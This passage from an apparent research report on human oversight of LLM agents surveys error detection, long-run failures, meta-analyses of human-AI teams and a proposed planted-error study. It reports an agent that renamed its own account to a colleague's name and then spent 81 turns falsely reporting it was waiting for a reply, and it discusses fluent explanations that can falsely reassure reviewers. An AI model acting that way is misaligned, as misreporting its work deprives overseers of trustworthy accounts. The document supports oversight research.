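Much of the older evidence comes from automation with fixed, narrow abilities. The ACT-R pilot struggled with ordinary English, and Skitka's aid could not give reasons for a wrong instruction. An LLM agent can give a fluent reason for almost anything it does. Such explanations may help a developer who asks good questions, but they can also reassure her when she should be suspicious. Experiments with machines that explained themselves poorly or not at all could therefore make oversight look easier than it is with LLM agents.

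What people learn about an agent can also go out of date. The students in Skitka's study used the same aid throughout, so their experience with it remained relevant. An LLM agent may get a new model every few months, and the company that sells it can change how people supervise it. Starting August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Users who had already chosen a default kept it, but others who were used to approving commands would see far fewer prompts.

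Long tasks also give errors more time to spread. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It changed its own account name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain how an early wrong step can cause a failure much later.

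A language model then traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure typically came after a further 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

Planted errors are usually in a short program or a single command, where the reviewer can see everything relevant at once. In a long run, a person who looks only at the last few steps may see an agent working correctly from a false assumption. That would make real errors harder to catch than planted ones. Evidence in the run's record could help a reviewer who knew where to look, but Wang and colleagues did not study human reviewers. They also chose only failed runs, mostly from older systems, and relied on a language model to locate where each error began.

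Better agents make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice, because developers and automatic tests remove visible errors most easily. Suppose an old agent makes eight visible errors and two silent ones in 100 jobs, and a new agent makes one visible error and one silent one. If people catch 90% of visible errors and 39% of silent ones, they catch 80% of the old agent's errors but only about 65% of the new agent's. The number that escape still falls from 2.0 to 0.7 per 100 jobs. If people also caught only 17% of the new agent's silent errors because errors had become rare, about 0.9 would escape. A system can therefore become safer even as people catch a smaller share of its errors, unless the remaining errors are much more harmful.

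### What 106 experiments found on average

Any single experiment may have an unusual task or an unusually weak AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

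On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The result depended strongly on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

One of the experiments included two tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 55% of the time, and together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

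The type of work also made a statistically significant difference. Combinations did worse than the better of the two when people chose among fixed options (−0.27), and somewhat better when they created something, such as text or an image (+0.19). The gain in creative work could be chance, because only 34 results concerned it.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, covers newer experiments, all with generative AI. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same.

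| Average difference, in standard deviations | Experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly older AI | Newer experiments, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Only 171 of the newer results included the AI working alone, so the −0.35 is based on a small part of the evidence. The researchers checked a sample of just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also excluded preprints, which left out many of the latest studies of agents because the field is so young.

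The newer review also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The earlier review had found only three experiments with such a fixed division. In the newer review, explanations from the AI were also associated with larger improvements over people working alone, whereas the earlier review had found no significant effect. Both findings are exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

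These averages are not a good reason to remove people from oversight. Most of the experiments scored overall performance, which can hide what happens when the AI fails, as in Skitka's flight task. It is also easier to tell whether the person or the AI is better after an experiment than before it. But as agents improve, more work will be of the kind where people's corrections have tended to make results worse.

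### The study that would settle most of this

Kargarnovin and colleagues call for research that follows teams over time in their normal setting. No study appears to have done this with LLM agents while also planting errors. The mammogram study is a good template because it tested professionals on rare targets during their ordinary work.

Suppose 40 software teams took part in a study for six months, each working on its own product with its usual agents. Once a week, researchers would plant an error in one piece of agent work for each team. If a team received 100 pieces of work a week, about 1% would contain a planted error. The errors should be realistic. Some should be silent, some should begin early in a long job, and some should arise where one person's agent passes work to another's.

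The teams would agree at the start to unannounced tests, and someone outside each team would stop the planted errors from reaching customers. Evans and colleagues took similar precautions. They kept their inserted cases out of official reports and told a radiologist about an inserted case only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal result on it. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case.

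For each planted error, researchers would record how far the team got along the oversight chain, along with its reviewing time and how much correct work it rejected. Together, the 40 teams would receive 360 planted errors in the first nine weeks and 360 in the last nine. That would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 30%. The real study would probably need more teams, because errors within a team aren't independent.

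Researchers could also randomly assign half the teams to have one person responsible for the combined result, with the authority to change any part of it, while the other teams share the job as usual. Within each group, they could give a random half of the teams each new version of the agent a month early, which would help separate changes in people from changes in the software.

Researchers would have to wait until the end of the study to reveal which planted errors a team had missed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines known targets as a way to make people miss fewer rare ones, so giving immediate feedback on planted errors could improve the error detection that the study was trying to measure. A separate group could receive immediate feedback to test whether it helps.

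All participants could also review a set of programs without AI at the beginning and end of the study, to see whether their own skill had changed. Only a comparison with similar developers who didn't use agents could show that the agents caused any change, and such developers are becoming harder to find. Wu and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026.
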